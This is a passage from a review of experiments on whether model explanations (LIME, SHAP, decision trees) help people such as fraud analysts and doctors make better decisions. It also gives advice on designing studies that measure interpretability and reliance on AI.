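Professionals doing their own jobs have benefited less from explanations. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), three fraud analysts reviewed online purchases that a model was unsure about. The analysts were 51% accurate with the model's risk score, and 57% to 60% accurate when they also saw a feature attribution from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter (a method for tree-based models). The gains were not statistically significant, and the analysts were most accurate (62%) when they saw neither the score nor an explanation.

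Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, tested the same analysts and methods under more realistic conditions. Fraud made up 15% of purchases, the real rate, instead of 50%, and analysts could pass a purchase to a senior colleague. The main outcome was the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. A missed fraud cost three times the purchase price, and a blocked legitimate purchase cost 0.8 times the price.

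| What analysts saw | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Seconds per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79 |
| Details and risk score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51 |
| Details, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 66 |
| Details, score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 58 |
| Details, score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56 |
| Details, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62 |

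LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter did not significantly change revenue or accuracy compared with the score alone, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts slower. Showing analysts random features worked about as well as showing them real explanations. Even so, analysts said they were sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME, compared with 24% with only the score.

Analysts were most accurate with LIME but also lost the most revenue, because they caught only 39% of fraud with it, compared with 49% with the score alone. Approving every purchase would have been correct about 85% of the time, so accuracy was a poor measure of performance on this task.

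With 500 purchases per condition, the study could easily have missed a small benefit, such as a true gain in accuracy of 4 or 5 points. The three analysts also saw the conditions in a fixed order, with SHAP as the first explanation and random features near the end, so practice may have made the later conditions look better.

Amarasinghe and colleagues write that the 2021 study by Jesus and colleagues found a significant gain in accuracy from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues reported no significant difference from showing the model's score alone. The later study by Amarasinghe and colleagues also found no significant difference. The two studies differ on the effect of the score itself, which lowered accuracy in the 2021 study and raised it in the later one.

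Neither study asked the analysts to predict what the model would do, so we don't know why the explanations failed. The analysts may have misread them, ignored them or already known what they highlighted. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model may rely on the same signals as the analysts. In interviews afterwards, one analyst reported ignoring explanations that didn't make sense, while another checked them carefully.

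*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

### Why question-answering studies are still useful

Amarasinghe and colleagues argue that being able to predict what a model will do is probably neither necessary nor sufficient for making better decisions with it, while Baer and colleagues call this ability a minimal requirement. The apartment experiments show that the ability is not sufficient. Whether it is necessary depends on how the interpretation is supposed to help.

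Some information improves people's decisions without helping them predict what a model will do. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes a simplified task of matching academic papers to reviewers. Explanations from popular methods made people more confident but worse at the task. Highlighting similar passages in the two documents improved their decisions, even though the highlights did not explain the model. An interpretation meant only to draw attention to useful facts may therefore still be useful when people score low on questions about the model.

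Someone who uses a tree to check whether a model relies on a forbidden feature has to read the tree correctly. If most practitioners can't, even with training and plenty of time, the tree is unlikely to help them when they are busy at work. A low score is therefore often more informative than a high one, provided that the questions are clear and the answer key is right.

Questions can also show where an interpretation fails. Baer and colleagues found that many people could not predict the AI even when the heatmap was fully correct. If they had measured only decisions, they might have found no benefit from the heatmaps and missed this problem. The fraud results would have been much easier to interpret if the analysts had also answered a few prediction questions.

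Low cost is another advantage. Baer and colleagues paid each participant £3, or about £600 in total, whereas the 2022 fraud study needed 3,500 decisions from the only three analysts available.

### When to trust the result and how to test it

A question-answering result is most trustworthy when people have to answer the same questions in their jobs. If auditors have to say which changes would reverse a loan decision, a study that asks them to do this measures a skill they need. The answers should also be true of the deployed model, and the test cases should include its mistakes. The result is less trustworthy when people at work could ignore the interpretation, or when they need to judge whether the model is right rather than predict its output.

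Before running a larger study, researchers should check that decisions could improve. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose estimating the gap between how well an ideal decision-maker would do with all the information about each case and how well one would do knowing only how common each outcome is. A pilot without explanations then shows how much of that gap people already close.

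Guo and colleagues applied this method to two earlier experiments. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews used little of the available information. Highlighting important words raised their accuracy by 10 points, but random highlights raised it by 7. Much of the benefit may therefore not have depended on which words were highlighted. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations added almost nothing to what people could already work out, so the researchers could have predicted that they would fail before recruiting anyone to test them. Accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 points.

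Suppose a question-answering study finds that doctors read a decision tree more accurately than a rule list when both explain the same random forest. A good follow-up would randomly assign doctors to see the forest's prediction alone, or with the tree, the list or a placebo explanation. They would diagnose each patient, see the prediction and any explanation, and then give a final diagnosis. Doctors should answer questions about the forest at the end, because answering them could change how they make decisions.

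*Adjust for Trust* (2025) defines two measures for cases where a person's first answer differs from the model's. Over-reliance is the share of the model's wrong answers that the person switches to, and under-reliance is the share of its right answers that the person does not switch to.

Suppose the forest is wrong about 10 of 40 patients, and a doctor at first disagrees with it on 6 of those 10 and on 8 of the other 30. If the doctor switches to the forest's answer on 3 of the 6, over-reliance is 50%. If the doctor keeps the original answer on 2 of the 8, under-reliance is 25%. These rates are based on only 6 and 8 of the 40 patients, so the study needs many more patients to measure them reliably.

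Giving a first answer can itself help people catch mistakes, which may be why the problem disappeared in the third apartment experiment. If doctors would not normally give a first answer, the study should skip that step and compare only final decisions.

To test whether question scores predict usefulness, researchers need to compare several formats. A correlation across individual doctors is weak evidence, because more skilled doctors may both answer more questions correctly and make better decisions. By chance alone, two formats would rank in the same order on both measures half the time, but four would do so only one time in 24.

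The follow-up should also test whether people learn to use the interpretation. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had collected. It compared people working with AI to whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. When people saw explanations but never saw the right answers, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations (95% credible interval 0.11 to 0.48). When they saw both, it did better by 0.30, though the interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48).

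None of these studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them could explain the result. Telling a random half of the doctors the correct diagnosis after each case would be a direct test. Feedback could also make some studies more realistic. The fraud analysts, for example, normally get feedback on their mistakes but got none during the experiment.
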